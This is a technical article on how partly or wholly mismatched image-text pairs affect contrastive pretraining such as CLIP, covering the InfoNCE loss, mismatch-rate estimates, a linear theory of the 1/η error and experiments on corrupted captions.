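# Partly aligned image-text pairs in contrastive pretraining: misalignment as label noise, and the remedies

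## Contrastive pretraining and the ways an image and its text fail to match

Contrastive pretraining trains two neural networks together, an image encoder and a text encoder, so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors while a picture and some other picture's caption get dissimilar ones. The best-known model trained this way is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP could sort photographs into categories for which it had seen no labelled examples, and researchers have since used its vectors for image search, captioning and guiding image generators.

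Contrastive pretraining treats every pair in the dataset as a correct match, but many are not. The text accompanying a photo on a web page may be an advertising slogan, and a cook in a video may be talking about flavour while the camera shows a chopping board. These are examples of cross-modal misalignment, which is any failure of a paired image (or video clip) and text to convey the same content, from a small omission to a complete mismatch. Since 2021 many researchers have treated it as a form of label noise, the long-studied problem of training data with wrong labels. This comparison suggests using existing remedies for label noise, so it matters how well it fits.

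### Two encoders and one loss

CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of numbers, and its text encoder turns a caption into a vector with the same number of entries. Both vectors are scaled to length one, so their dot product is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Radford and colleagues trained both encoders from scratch, so any agreement between the two comes from the image-text pairs.

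Training proceeds in batches. For a batch of N pairs, the model computes the similarity of every image with every caption, which gives an N × N matrix. The N cells on the diagonal hold the pairs that came from the web. The other N² − N cells hold combinations that nobody found together. CLIP's batches had 32,768 pairs, so each matrix had about a billion cells. Here is a batch of three, with invented similarities:

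| | "a black cat asleep on a sofa" | "a man swings a tennis racket" | "share some with your friends!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| photo of a cat | **0.30** | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| photo of a tennis player | 0.10 | **0.35** | 0.05 |
| photo of a beach | 0.10 | 0.15 | **0.05** |

Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$. The loss first turns each row into probabilities with a softmax, then penalises a low probability on the diagonal:

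$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}, \qquad L_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{ii}$$

The same calculation down the columns gives a text-to-image loss, and CLIP minimises the average of the two losses. This is the InfoNCE loss. Radford and colleagues trace it to Sohn's 2016 work on metric learning. Oord and colleagues popularised it under its present name in 2018, and Zhang and colleagues adapted it to medical images and their reports in 2020.

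The number $\tau$ is the temperature. With $\tau$ = 0.1, the cat photo's three scores become 3, 1 and 0.5. Its own caption gets a probability of 0.82, so the loss for that row is −log 0.82, or 0.20. The loss for the tennis row is slightly lower, at 0.12. In the beach row, the found caption gets a probability of only 0.19, for a loss of 1.68. The three photos have equal scores in the third column, so each gets a probability of one third and the loss is log 3, about 1.10, the value for pure guessing. The batch's loss, averaged over rows and columns, is 0.59, and the beach pair accounts for nearly four fifths of it.

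A lower temperature exaggerates differences in similarity. CLIP learns $\tau$ during training, starting from 0.07 and never going below 0.01. At 0.01, the cat row's loss would be practically zero and the beach row's would be 10.

The derivative of a row's loss with respect to each scaled score is $p_{ij}$ off the diagonal and $p_{ii} - 1$ on it. For the beach photo, a training step therefore pulls "share some with your friends!" closer with a strength of 0.81, and pushes away the cat caption with a strength of 0.31 and the tennis caption with 0.51. The pull is wrong because the caption does not describe the beach.

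This calculation uses no human-supplied labels. In Radford and colleagues' pseudocode, a single line generates the labels by counting from 0 to n − 1, so row 0 goes with column 0, row 1 with column 1, and so on. The only supervision is the assumption that the pairs on the diagonal match and all the others don't.

### Where the pairs come from

For still images, the text usually comes from alt-text, an HTML attribute for when an image cannot appear. Screen readers read it aloud to blind users, and search engines use it to index pages. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes building a large public dataset by finding image tags with alt-text in Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and storing each image and its text as a pair. However, people who write alt-text don't have to describe the picture. When Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018) built the 3.3 million pairs of *Conceptual Captions*, they had to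 discard search-engine keywords, Twitter hashtags and texts such as "The meaning of life".

For video, the text is speech. In *HowTo100M*, Miech, Zhukov and colleagues (2019) took 23,611 practical tasks from WikiHow, searched YouTube for videos on how to do them, and kept 1.22 million videos with English subtitles. Uploaders had written some of the subtitles, and speech recognition had produced the rest. Each subtitle line became the caption for the stretch of video in which it is spoken, which gave 136 million clip-caption pairs averaging four seconds and four content words. In *End-to-End Learning of Visual Representations from Uncurated Instructional Videos*, Miech, Laptev and colleagues (2019) remark that people make such videos to attract views, not to train models.

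These datasets are too large to check by hand. One person judging a pair every second, day and night, would need more than twelve years to get through CLIP's 400 million. Any checks are therefore automatic. The LAION-5B team discarded English pairs to which an existing CLIP model gave a similarity below 0.28, while Google trained ALIGN expecting scale to make up for the noise. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) notes that OpenAI never released CLIP's dataset, so outsiders cannot count how many bad pairs the model learned from.

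### The kinds of failure

The crudest failure is text unrelated to the image. In *Learning with Noisy Correspondence for Cross-modal Matching*, Huang, Niu and colleagues (2021) found several such captions in a subset of Conceptual Captions, including "Share some with your friends!" and "digital art selected for the #". The equivalent in narrated video is the presenter asking viewers to subscribe.

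Text can also describe the image but leave things out. In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this selection bias. Their example is a photo of a large black cat whose caption mentions the animal and its colour but not its size. Every caption omits something, so by this standard no pair is perfectly aligned.

Cai and colleagues use the term perturbation bias for captions that misstate the content, such as one that describes the same cat as red. Even captions that people wrote for the purpose contain such errors. In MS-COCO, a standard dataset of about 123,000 photos with five human-written captions each, annotators found a picture of kites captioned "A group of birds flying above the beach".

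In video, the narration can also be mistimed. In an example from the second paper by Miech and his co-workers, someone is sanding wood, but the words "sander" and "sanding down" occur in the lines of narration next to the one paired with the clip. People announce a step before they do it or explain it afterwards, and sometimes they say nothing because the picture is clear enough. Han, Xie and Zisserman (2022), in *Temporal Alignment Networks for Long-term Video*, add that the sentences often come in a different order from the actions, so shifting the whole transcript by a few seconds would not align them.

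The last failure occurs off the diagonal, when a caption also fits another image in the batch. The MS-COCO caption "A man that is standing up and has a tennis racquet" belongs to one photo but fits many others. If a second tennis player replaced the beach in the batch above, the loss would push the tennis caption away from a photo that it describes accurately. *ECCV Caption* (Chun, Kim and colleagues, 2022) measured how common such matches are in MS-COCO. Five matching models proposed candidates from the test photos and captions, and human workers judged them. After adding some matches from an earlier annotation project, the team counted 17.9 fitting captions per image where the dataset lists 5, and 8.5 fitting images per caption where it lists 1.

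How much this matters for web data is debatable. Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining*, think that web captions are specific enough to make the diagonal assumption roughly true, unlike radiology reports, where a sentence like "no pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lungs) holds for a large share of all patients. When they trained a CLIP-style model on chest X-rays in batches of 1,024, it learned nothing, and the loss stayed near log 1,024, the value for guessing. Web data is clearly far from that extreme. Still, at the MS-COCO test set's rate of 8.5 fitting images in 5,000, a batch of 32,768 would contain about fifty fitting images for every caption. Photos on the web are more varied than those in MS-COCO, so the true number is presumably lower, though it need not be negligible.

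A small experimental result also hints that some supposed negatives are matching pairs. *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023) compares two additions to CLIP's loss. An extra term on the diagonal pairs raised average accuracy over six classification datasets from 39.2% to 41.3%. An extra penalty on the similarity of off-diagonal pairs raised it only to 39.5%, and the paper suggests such matches as the reason.

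In label-noise terms, an unrelated caption on the diagonal is a false positive, and a fitting caption off the diagonal is a false negative. A caption that is merely incomplete, such as one that omits the size of the cat, is neither. Huang and colleagues coined the term noisy correspondence for false positives, but later definitions, such as the one in *Learning with Dual-level Noisy Correspondence for Multi-modal Entity Alignment* (2025), include both kinds of error. Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning the Noisy Correspondence Makes CLIP More Robust*, point out that careless collection produces false positives, while larger batches make false negatives more likely.

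### How often pairs fail

Papers on this topic often cite two estimates of the share of mismatched pairs, about half in HowTo100M and 3% to 20% in Conceptual Captions. Both come from small manual checks, and both have lost some of their original meaning through repeated citation.

The HowTo100M figure comes from the dataset's own paper, in which Miech and colleagues inspected 400 random clip-caption pairs and found that in 51% of them at least one object or action in the caption was visible in the clip. Their second paper, which introduced the MIL-NCE loss so that a clip could be matched to any of several nearby sentences, restated this as "around 50%" of pairs not being aligned. Cai and colleagues cite that second paper for "over 50%". The margin of error for a sample of 400 is about five percentage points either way, so the rewording matters little.

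The criterion is a bigger worry, because a single visible word is enough to pass. A pair passes if the presenter mentions a knife while a knife lies on the table, whatever the rest of the sentence is about. Han, Xie and Zisserman applied a stricter criterion to 80 videos (ten hours) from the same dataset. They could match only 30% of the narrated sentences to anything the video shows, and only 15% were well aligned with it in time. They counted sentences rather than subtitle lines, so the two counts are not strictly comparable. But the clean fraction of HowTo100M, the share of pairs that really match (often written η), could be put at 0.51 or 0.15 depending on what counts as a match.

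Huang and colleagues write that about 3% to 20% of the correspondences in Conceptual Captions are incorrect, citing Sharma and colleagues. The cited paper doesn't give that range, but it reports ratings for a sample of about 4,000 pairs, each of which three professional raters marked as good or bad. At least one rater approved 96.9% of the pairs, at least two approved 90.3%, and all three approved 78.5%. The two ends of the range therefore come from counting the same votes in different ways, since all three raters rejected 3.1% of the pairs and at least one rejected 21.5%. The natural single figure is 9.7%, the share that at least two raters rejected.

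Even that number does not quite measure mismatch. The raters were told to use common sense and given no definition of good or bad, so a clumsy caption could fail even if it fitted the picture. Clumsy captions were likely, since the pipeline replaces names with general terms, such as "actors" for "Harrison Ford and Calista Flockhart". The sample was also drawn from heavily filtered data. Only 0.2% of the candidate pairs got through, and one filter removed any pair in which no word of the text corresponded to anything an image classifier had recognised. Raw alt-text must be much worse. The range has spread anyway, and *HaNa* (Zhong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) still gives 3% to 20% as the share of mismatched pairs in its own subset of the data.

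### From wrong classes to wrong pairs

Label noise usually means wrong labels in classification data, such as photos of cats labelled "dog". A large network trained on such data will eventually memorise the mistakes, but it tends to learn simple regularities first, so early in training the mislabelled photos have a higher loss than the others. Many remedies therefore treat high-loss examples as suspect and drop them, give them less weight, or replace their labels with the network's own predictions.

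Huang and colleagues extended the idea of label noise to image-text pairs. They give each pair a label $y$, which is 1 if the image and text belong together and 0 if they do not. Every pair in a web dataset is in effect labeled $y = 1$, and this label is wrong for an unknown portion of them. In their experiments, these errors seriously hurt performance, and a method that sorts pairs by their loss during training repaired much of the damage.

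They also saw that the remedies from classification do not transfer directly. A classifier's predicted label can replace a wrong one, but a matching model outputs a similarity score, so someone has to choose the threshold for a match. A corrected label may then be a value such as 0.6, which the usual matching losses cannot use because they require binary labels.

Two deeper differences lie behind these technical obstacles. The first is that image-text data has no fixed set of classes from which to choose a corrected label. A cat photo labeled "dog" becomes a good training example once it is relabeled "cat". If a beach photo is paired with "share some with your friends!", finding the error shows only that this text is wrong, and the dataset may not contain the right caption. Radford and colleagues describe each training batch as a small classification problem with 32,768 classes and one example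 per class, but those classes are just the captions in that batch, and there may be no suitable one for a given photo.

The second difference is that a caption can match its image to a degree. The method of Huang and colleagues marked a pair with the caption "family walking on a beach" as noise, although the image does involve a beach. Chun and colleagues expected such cases and let their workers choose among "100% YES", "Partially YES, but", "Mostly NO, because" and "100% NO". Raters of Conceptual Captions disagreed with each other on 18.4% of the pairs, which also suggests that matching comes in degrees. Captions on the web usually fit their images only partly, whereas photos that could show either a cat or a dog are rare.

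The label-noise view therefore describes unrelated text well but omission poorly. This distinction is easy to overlook in experiments because researchers commonly create noise by shuffling some of the captions in a clean dataset, which produces almost only unrelated text.

### Measuring a trained model

Researchers judge the effects of bad pairs and of remedies mainly by two tests that use the model's learned similarity measure.

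In retrieval, the model ranks all the captions in a test set by their similarity to an image, or all the images by their similarity to a caption. Recall at K (R@K) is the share of queries for which a correct item is among the first K results. On the 5,000 test images of MS-COCO, the largest CLIP model ranked a correct caption first for 58.4% of the images and the correct image first for 37.8% of the captions. Finding a caption is easier because each image has five correct captions.

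Zero-shot classification turns class names into captions, such as "A photo of a dog", and assigns each image to the most similar caption. The model needs no training examples from the target dataset. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images.

Retrieval scores have the same flaw as the training labels, because they treat only the original pairs as matches. If the model answers a query with a photo that fits the caption but belongs to another pair, R@1 counts it as an error. Chun and colleagues found that the official MS-COCO pairs cover only about a fifth of the captions that people accept for an image, and about a seventh of the images they accept for a caption. They re-ranked 25 models on their corrected data, using a measure that takes into account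 all the fitting items, not just the first. The new ranking agreed only loosely with the R@1 ranking on the usual 1,000-image test (a rank correlation of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement). Small differences in R@1 between two methods therefore deserve some suspicion.

Zero-shot classification avoids most of this, because people have assigned the classes and each image normally has one. But a class name covers little more than the main subject of a photo, so a model could do well on ImageNet and still have learned very little about the sizes, colours and positions that captions often leave out.

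## What wholly mismatched pairs do to training

InfoNCE pulls an image and an unrelated caption together more strongly than it pulls a matched pair, but the pulls from many random mismatched pairs largely cancel out.

### The pull on a single pair

The loss for image $i$ has two parts, the scaled similarity of the found pair and a term that covers the whole row:

$$L_i = -\log p_{ii} = -\frac{s_{ii}}{\tau} + \log\sum_{k}\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)$$

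The derivative of the first part with respect to $s_{ii}$ is $-1/\tau$. The derivative of the log-sum with respect to any similarity in the row is that caption's softmax probability divided by $\tau$. Together they give

$$\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_{ii}} = -\frac{1-p_{ii}}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_{ij}} = \frac{p_{ij}}{\tau} \quad (j \neq i)$$

Apart from the factor $1/\tau$, these are the pull and push strengths given earlier for the beach photo. Since the probabilities in a row add up to one, the pull on the found caption equals the sum of all the pushes, as Wang and Liu (2020) point out in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*.

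The factor $1/\tau$ is the same for every pair in the batch, so it can be ignored when comparing them. Suppose a partly trained model gives a cat photo's correct caption a probability of 0.9, so the pull on this pair has a strength of 0.1. The pull on a mismatched pair with a probability of 0.001 is 0.999, about ten times as strong. Once the correct pair reaches 0.99, the ratio is about a hundred to one.

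There is no such imbalance at the start of training. An untrained CLIP gives each of the 32,768 captions in a batch roughly the same tiny probability, so every pair contributes almost its full pull. If a tenth of the pairs are mismatched, they contribute a tenth of the total. Once the matched pairs have all reached a probability of 0.9 and the mismatched ones are still at 0.001, the mismatched pairs contribute 0.1 × 0.999 ≈ 0.100 per pair in the batch and the matched pairs contribute 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.090, so more than half of the pull comes from mismatched pairs.

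If a cat photo comes with a slogan, the pushes away from the other captions in its row also add up to 0.999. They fall mainly on the captions with the highest probabilities, which are those of other cat photos in the batch. Training thus moves the photo towards the slogan and away from captions that describe it well. Wang and Liu show that a lower temperature concentrates the pushes on the nearest few captions.

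### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

A strong pull from one pair has little effect on its own, because the encoders' weights change by the sum of the pulls from all pairs. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 beach photos have random captions. The 9,000 correct captions all pull towards roughly the same region of the vector space, so even at a strength of 0.1 each, their pulls add up to about 900. If the 1,000 wrong captions point in random directions, their pulls partly cancel, and the sum grows only with the square root of their number, reaching about 32 at a full strength of 1 each.

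Systematic errors don't cancel in this way. If a travel company put "book now for our best rates" under every beach photo on its site, those pairs would all pull the model in the same direction, and it would learn the slogan as a description of beaches. Collecting more of the company's pages would only strengthen that association.

Memorisation is the other exception. The wrong pulls cancel only if whatever the network learns from one beach photo applies to all of them. A large network can instead adjust its response to one particular photo or caption, and then nothing opposes the wrong pull.

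*Captured by Captions* (Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025) measured how much CLIP memorises its training pairs. They trained pairs of models on MS-COCO, one with a given set of image-text pairs and one without it. Each image-text pair's alignment score is the similarity of the image and its caption minus the average similarity of each to random test items. The memorisation score is the difference between the two models' alignment scores. An easily matched pair gets a low memorisation score because the model that never trained on it also matches it.

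The team then shuffled the captions of 500 out of 5,000 such pairs. The shuffled pairs had an average memorisation score of 0.586, against 0.440 for the others. This is expected, because a model can learn to match a cat photo with a tennis caption only by memorising the pair. The intact pairs scored almost the same as in a model trained without shuffling (0.438), so the wrong pairs did not make the model memorise the right ones more.

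MS-COCO is small, and these models went through it 100 times, which makes memorisation easy. But Wang and colleagues report that poorly captioned and atypical pairs were still the most memorised when they trained on a much larger dataset and never repeated a pair. Memorised errors also do some harm. Retraining without the hundred most memorised pairs improved a linear probe on ImageNet, a test in which a simple classifier learns from the frozen image vectors. Removing many more pairs made the result worse, probably because unusual but correct pairs were removed too.

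### A linear model of random mismatches

The cancelling argument says that random errors do limited harm, without saying how much. Pareek, Oh and Du (2025), in *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, answer this for a simplified model in which everything is linear. An image is a vector $x$ with $d$ entries and a text is a vector $\tilde x$ with $\tilde d$ entries:

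$$x = Uz + \xi, \qquad \tilde x = \tilde U\tilde z + \tilde\xi$$

Here $z$ and $\tilde z$ hold $r$ latent variables, the hidden facts that an image and a text can share, such as which animal is present. The matrices $U$ and $\tilde U$ turn them into image and text data. The noise terms $\xi$ and $\tilde\xi$ represent everything else, and they are independent of each other and of the latent variables. With probability η the pair is clean and $\tilde z = z$. Otherwise $\tilde z$ is a fresh random draw, as if the caption came from elsewhere in the dataset.

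The encoders are matrices $G$ and $\tilde G$ that reduce the image and the text to $r$ numbers each, and $s_{ij}$ is the dot product of the results. In place of the softmax, the loss takes a plain average of differences:

$$L = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}(s_{ij}-s_{ii}) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert G^{\top}\tilde G\rVert_F^2$$

It still rewards high similarity within found pairs and low similarity elsewhere. The last term merely stops the encoders from growing without limit.

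Multiplying out the sums turns the first part into $-\mathrm{Tr}(G S_n \tilde G^{\top})$, where

$$S_n = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i}(x_i-\bar x)(\tilde x_i-\bar{\tilde x})^{\top}$$

is the cross-covariance matrix. Each of its cells records how strongly one entry of the image vector varies together with one entry of the text vector. The data affect the loss only through this matrix, and the best encoders follow from it directly:

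$$G^{\top}\tilde G = \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathrm{SVD}_r(S_n)$$

A singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into pairs of directions, here one for images and one for texts, ranked by how strongly the two vary together. Training amounts to keeping the top $r$ pairs of directions.

*Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data* (Nakada, Gulluk and colleagues, 2023) introduces this reduction and connects it to CLIP's real loss. With linear encoders, each gradient step on InfoNCE moves towards the SVD of a weighted cross-covariance, whose weights change during training. The weight on a found pair is $1-p_{ii}$, averaged over the two directions, which is the pull derived above. The simplified loss weights all found pairs equally.

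### Why the error grows as 1/η

What does $S_n$ look like with unlimited data? A clean pair contributes $U\tilde U^{\top}$ on average, because its two latent vectors are identical. A mismatched pair contributes zero on average, because its latent vectors are independent, and so do all the noise terms. The limit is therefore

$$S = \eta\, U\tilde U^{\top}$$

Mismatched pairs weaken the signal without changing its directions. With enough data, the SVD would recover the correct directions from a dataset with any nonzero fraction of correctly matched pairs.

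With $n$ pairs, $S_n$ misses this limit by a random amount of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, taking $d$ as the larger of the two dimensions. This amount hardly depends on η. A standard result on singular vectors says that such a disturbance tilts them by at most about its own size divided by the strength of the signal, which here is η. So

$$\text{error} \lesssim \frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{r\,d}{n}}$$

up to factors that depend on the noise level. The error combines the sines of the angles between the learned and the true directions, for whichever of the two encoders is worse.

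Nakada and colleagues proved essentially this upper bound. They took it as evidence that contrastive learning withstands wrong pairs as long as a reasonable share are right, because for a fixed η the error still shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Pareek and colleagues tightened the bound slightly and added a lower bound, which shows that the factor 1/η is not an artifact of the analysis.

The proof uses the simplest case, with one latent variable and noise only in the images. The learned text direction is then exactly right. The learned image direction has a component of length about η along the true direction and a stray component perpendicular to it. The stray component comes from chance correlations between the latent variables and the image noise, and its length is about $\sqrt{d/(\gamma n)}$, where $1/\gamma$ is the variance of the noise. Dividing the stray component by the true one gives an error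 of at least order $(1/\eta)\sqrt{d/(\gamma n)}$. A wrong pair adds no more to the stray component than a right pair would, but it increases the error because it adds nothing to the true component.

Take η = 0.25. The error is proportional to $1/(0.25\sqrt{n}) = 4/\sqrt{n}$, which equals $1/\sqrt{n/16}$. That is the error of a clean dataset one sixteenth the size. In general, $n$ pairs with a clean fraction η are worth $\eta^2 n$ clean pairs:

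| Clean fraction η | Correct pairs in 100 million | Clean dataset with the same error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 million | 81 million |
| 0.5 | 50 million | 25 million |
| 0.25 | 25 million | 6.25 million |
| 0.1 | 10 million | 1 million |

The gap between the last two columns shows how much keeping the wrong pairs increases the error. At η = 0.25, someone who knew which pairs were wrong could delete them, train on the remaining 25 million and halve the error. Pareek and colleagues' main theorem concerns how much of this reduction a trained filter can achieve.

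Because η is squared, the definition of a match also matters more. If the mismatches in HowTo100M were random, the dataset would be equivalent to a clean one 26% of its size under the loose criterion (η = 0.51) and about 2% of its size under the strict one (η = 0.15). Google hoped that scale would make up for the noise in ALIGN's data. By the formula, it can, but each halving of η requires four times as many pairs.

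### What the model leaves out

The theorem requires $n$ to be at least of order $1/\eta^2$ times the dimension and a noise factor, so the equivalent clean dataset must have more pairs than the data have dimensions. Below that size, random fluctuations drown out the signal, whose strength is $\eta$, and the SVD may return meaningless directions. Pareek and colleagues tested this on 10 million artificial pairs with ten image dimensions. As they lowered the clean fraction from 1, the measured error grew in proportion to $1/\eta$ until it departed from that trend near $\eta = 0.001$, the bottom of their range, where the dimension divided by $\eta^2$ equals the number of pairs.

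Linearity is a bigger restriction. The simplified loss pulls every found pair equally hard, so wrong pairs don't grow more dominant during training as they do under InfoNCE. The model also can't memorise in the sense above, because its two matrices are too small to store individual photos. Since the theorem leaves out both effects, it could understate the harm in a real network, though nobody has derived by how much.

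The mismatches must also be random. If the wrong captions followed a pattern, so that the average product of image and caption latent variables over the mismatched pairs was a nonzero matrix $M = E[z\tilde z^{\top}]$, the cross-covariance would converge to $U(\eta I + (1-\eta)M)\tilde U^{\top}$, and more data would bring the encoders closer to the wrong solution.

The theorem's measure of error would usually not detect this, because it measures only whether each encoder has found the right set of directions, not whether the two encoders link them correctly. A model that had systematically exchanged cats and dogs could still get a perfect score. Pareek and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the measure suits tasks that use one encoder at a time, whereas zero-shot classification needs both. They also note that with every caption shuffled (η = 0), one could still find the right directions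 by analysing the images and the texts separately. The factor 1/η therefore comes from learning only from the pairing.

In a small experiment, Nakada and colleagues tested how mismatched pairs affect the links a model learns. They paired 500 handwritten digits with 500 pictures of clothing by an arbitrary rule, such as every 2 with every pullover. They trained neural networks on the pairs with InfoNCE, deleting each correct pair with some probability and adding each incorrect one with the same probability. To test a clothing picture, they found the most similar digit and checked whether it belonged to the right class. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

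| Distortion probability | Resulting clean fraction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 68.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 62.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 15.9% |

The paper gives only the distortion probability, which makes the data look cleaner than they were. With ten classes, nine tenths of all possible pairs are incorrect, so adding a tenth of those produces about as many wrong pairs as right ones. The clean fractions in the table follow from this count. Accuracy held up well with half the pairs wrong but fell almost to chance with four fifths wrong. A formula of the form 1/η would predict a steadier decline, and this collapse looks more like the signal becoming smaller than the fluctuations. The experiment used 500 items per side, so it is weak evidence of where the limit would lie for web data.

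### Corrupting real training data

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, ran the corresponding test on photographs. They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on YFCC15M, about 15 million Flickr photos with text, after randomly swapping 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the captions. Then they froze the image encoders and fitted linear probes.

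Swapping 5% or 10% of captions slightly raised average probe accuracy on 14 standard datasets, and swapping more lowered it. In these datasets, the probe's training and test images came from the same source. When the test images were of a different kind, such as sketches for a probe trained on photographs, accuracy fell from 5% onwards.

The improvement is surprising, and the linear theory cannot explain it. Chen and colleagues look for an explanation in the singular values of the image vectors. Swapped captions made these values more even, so the vectors spread over more dimensions. Some extra spread may help a classifier tell classes apart, but with more noise the added dimensions would mostly hold memorised errors. The strongest direction also became less dominant as results on unfamiliar kinds of images worsened. This explanation fits the curves, but it rests on correlations across five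 noise levels.

Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about CLIP. First, the data were already noisy before any captions were swapped, since Flickr users write whatever they like under their photos. Swapping 10% of captions therefore reduces the clean fraction from an unknown η to 0.9η, which by the formula should raise the error by 11%. Second, a linear probe never uses the text encoder, so it cannot show whether the model has linked photos to the wrong captions. *Impact of Noisy Supervision in Foundation Model Learning* (2024) later extended the design to a transformer image encoder, the 12-million-pair dataset CC12M, and tests of object detection and segmentation, which also evaluate the image encoder.

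Changing the loss can make a difference. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, introduced SigLIP, which replaces CLIP's softmax with a separate yes-or-no judgement for every cell of the batch matrix:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-y_{ij}(t\,s_{ij}+b)\right)}$$

The label $y_{ij}$ is 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. The scale $t$ corresponds to $1/\tau$, and the bias $b$ starts at −10 because almost all cells are negatives.

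To compare the sigmoid and softmax losses under noise, the team trained medium-sized models on 3.6 billion examples in batches of 16,384. With a set probability, they replaced images with random pixels, replaced texts with random tokens, or shuffled the pairing within a batch. They also combined these corruptions. Only the shuffling resembles unrelated captions on the web, because random pixels and tokens are easy to tell from real photos and sentences. The sigmoid models performed better than the softmax models under every kind of corruption, including as it became more severe.

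Zhai and colleagues mention a similar finding for classifiers but give no mechanism, though the formulas suggest one. Under the sigmoid loss, as under softmax, the pull on a found pair is one minus its match probability, so a wrong pair pulls just as hard. The losses differ in how they push captions away. Under softmax, a cat photo with a slogan for a caption pushes away the other cat captions with a combined strength of 0.999, compared with 0.1 if its caption had been right and had reached a match probability of 0.9. Under the sigmoid loss, the push on each caption depends only on that caption's similarity to the photo, so the slogan doesn't directly affect it.

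Most recent tests are much smaller. *PCSR* (2025), which proposes a remedy, is typical. It randomly mismatches 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the pairs in MS-COCO and Flickr30K, two sets of captioned photos, and measures retrieval. Most of these rates are far above the 3% to 20% that researchers quote for Conceptual Captions.

*ReCon* (2025), which proposes another remedy, uses CLIP as a comparison. After fine-tuning on MS-COCO with 20% of pairs mismatched, the smaller of two CLIP models ranked a correct caption first for 21.4% of the test images. With 50% mismatched, it did so for 10.9%. Caption-to-image R@1, the share of captions for which the model ranked the correct image first, fell from 14.8% to 7.8%.

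The table in that paper also has a row for 0% noise, where the same model scores 50.2% and 30.4%. This row appears to show CLIP before any fine-tuning, because its figures for the larger model, 58.4% and 37.8%, are identical to the zero-shot scores that OpenAI published. The drop from 50.2% to 21.4% at 20% noise therefore combines the effect of wrong pairs with that of fine-tuning itself, and separating them would require a model fine-tuned on the intact data. The drop between 20% and 50% noise doesn't have this problem, but it comes from a small dataset. Training normally makes many passes over a small dataset, which gives a network far more chance to memorise each wrong pair than a single pass over billions of web images would.

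## What captions that omit or misstate part of the image do to training

Random mismatches weaken the signal about every attribute, but with enough data the correct pairs can still outweigh them. If captions of cat photos never mention the cat's size, however, adding more such pairs won't help the model learn about size.

Cai and colleagues developed a theory of captions that omit part of the image (selection bias) or misstate it (perturbation bias). They conclude that a model doesn't learn the attributes that captions omit, and that this can be useful. The evidence is much better for the first conclusion than for the second.

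### A model of incomplete captions

In their model, an image depends on two groups of hidden variables. The semantic variables $s$ are facts that a person could put into words, such as an object's shape, size and colour. The image-specific variables $m_x$ cover the rest, such as camera noise. A function $g_x$ turns both into a picture:

$$x = g_x(s, m_x)$$

This function is invertible, so in principle every semantic variable can be read off the image. The caption draws on only some of them. Let $T$ be the set of variables that the text mentions and $W$ the part of $T$ that it sometimes gets wrong. Then

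$$t = g_t(\tilde s_T, m_t)$$

where $m_t$ covers features of the text alone, such as its tone. The values $\tilde s_T$ are the true ones, except that in each pair chance decides which variables in $W$ take a new random value. The remaining set, $K = T \setminus W$, holds the variables that captions always mention and never alter.

If the caption for a large black cat calls it red and omits its size, then $T$ = {shape, colour} and $W$ = {colour}, so $K$ contains only shape.

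### Why the encoders ignore the rest

The theorem concerns a loss that is easier to analyse than InfoNCE:

$$L = E\,\lVert f_x(x) - f_t(t)\rVert - \tfrac12\big[H(f_x(x)) + H(f_t(t))\big]$$

Here $f_x$ and $f_t$ are the image and text encoders. The first term is the average distance between paired vectors. The entropy $H$ measures how widely the vectors spread, so the second term has roughly the same effect as InfoNCE's pushes.

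Each encoder outputs as many numbers as there are variables in $K$, all between 0 and 1. The lowest possible loss is zero, and encoders reach it only if every image has exactly the same vector as its caption and the vectors fill the available space evenly. Cai and colleagues prove that all such encoders satisfy

$$f_x(x) = f_t(t) = h(s_K)$$

for some smooth function $h$, with probability one. The learned vectors depend only on variables that captions both mention and leave unaltered.

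The caption omits the cat's size, so its vector cannot depend on size, and neither can the image's vector, which has to equal the caption's. The vectors cannot encode colour either, because the same photo could have come with "black" or "red", and its single vector must equal the vectors of both captions. The vectors do encode shape, because otherwise they would not spread out.

This result describes the best encoders given unlimited data, so it does not depend on the number of pairs. Training on more pairs of the same kind would only bring a model closer to encoders that ignore size and colour.

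However, the theorem probably overstates the effect of misstatements on real training. In the theorem, any nonzero chance of an error puts colour in $W$, so the best encoders ignore colour even if only one caption in a million gets it wrong. This is because the loss can reach zero only if the image and caption vectors agree exactly, and the encoders have no spare outputs for a variable that captions nearly always get right. CLIP's vectors, by contrast, have hundreds of entries, and its loss rewards encoding attributes that captions usually get right.

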